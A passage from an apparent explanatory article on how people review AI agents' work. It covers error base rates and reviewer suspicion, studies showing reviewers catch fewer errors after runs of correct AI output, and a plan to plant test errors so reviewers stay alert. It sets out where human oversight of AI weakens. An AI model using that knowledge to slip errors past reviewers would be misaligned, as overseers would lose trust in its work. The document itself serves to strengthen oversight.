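|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 77% | 23% |
| 1 in 3 | 61% | 11% |
| 1 in 20 | 11% | 0.3% |

This calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally alert and skilled in every row, and that a missed error is as bad as a false alarm. When errors occur in 1 of 20 jobs, a reviewer should be as suspicious as in the first row if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. In the account example, a miss costs $20,000 and an unnecessary check about $40, so the manager has good reason to stay suspicious, but may become less suspicious after 50 accurate notes.

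A short run of correct work may make reviewers less careful. In the Python study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

A trial can deliberately build reviewers' trust before introducing errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Every group saw the ten correct suggestions, so the experiment can't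 show how much they affected the results.

Another option is to vary the error rate. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) randomly assigned people to see an AI tool make one, three or five errors in ten tasks, and measured how much they relied on the tool. A trial of notes could use the same design to test whether a structured note still helps when errors are less frequent.

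#### Planting errors in everyday work

A full trial at a realistic error rate would take a lot of reviewing time. If 1 job in 20 contained an error, each group would need 2,800 reviews to include 140 errors, or about 470 hours at ten minutes per review. A more practical approach is to run the main trial with frequent errors and then plant occasional ones in everyday work. According to American Banker, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends that companies plant errors regularly, track which ones reviewers find, and share the results anonymously with the team.

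A team that reviews 200 jobs a week could add ten planted errors a week and have 280 after 28 weeks, which is roughly enough to compare two kinds of note. The harness has to block the action in every planted job, so that approving a bad list doesn't delete anybody's account. The team should tell reviewers in advance that some jobs are tests, and tell them right after each decision whether they missed an error.

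That feedback may be useful in itself. After the first three tasks in the Python study, participants learned which of their programs were wrong. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They checked about as often as before, but chose better checks and understood the results more often. Their confidence hardly changed. Practice could explain some of the improvement.
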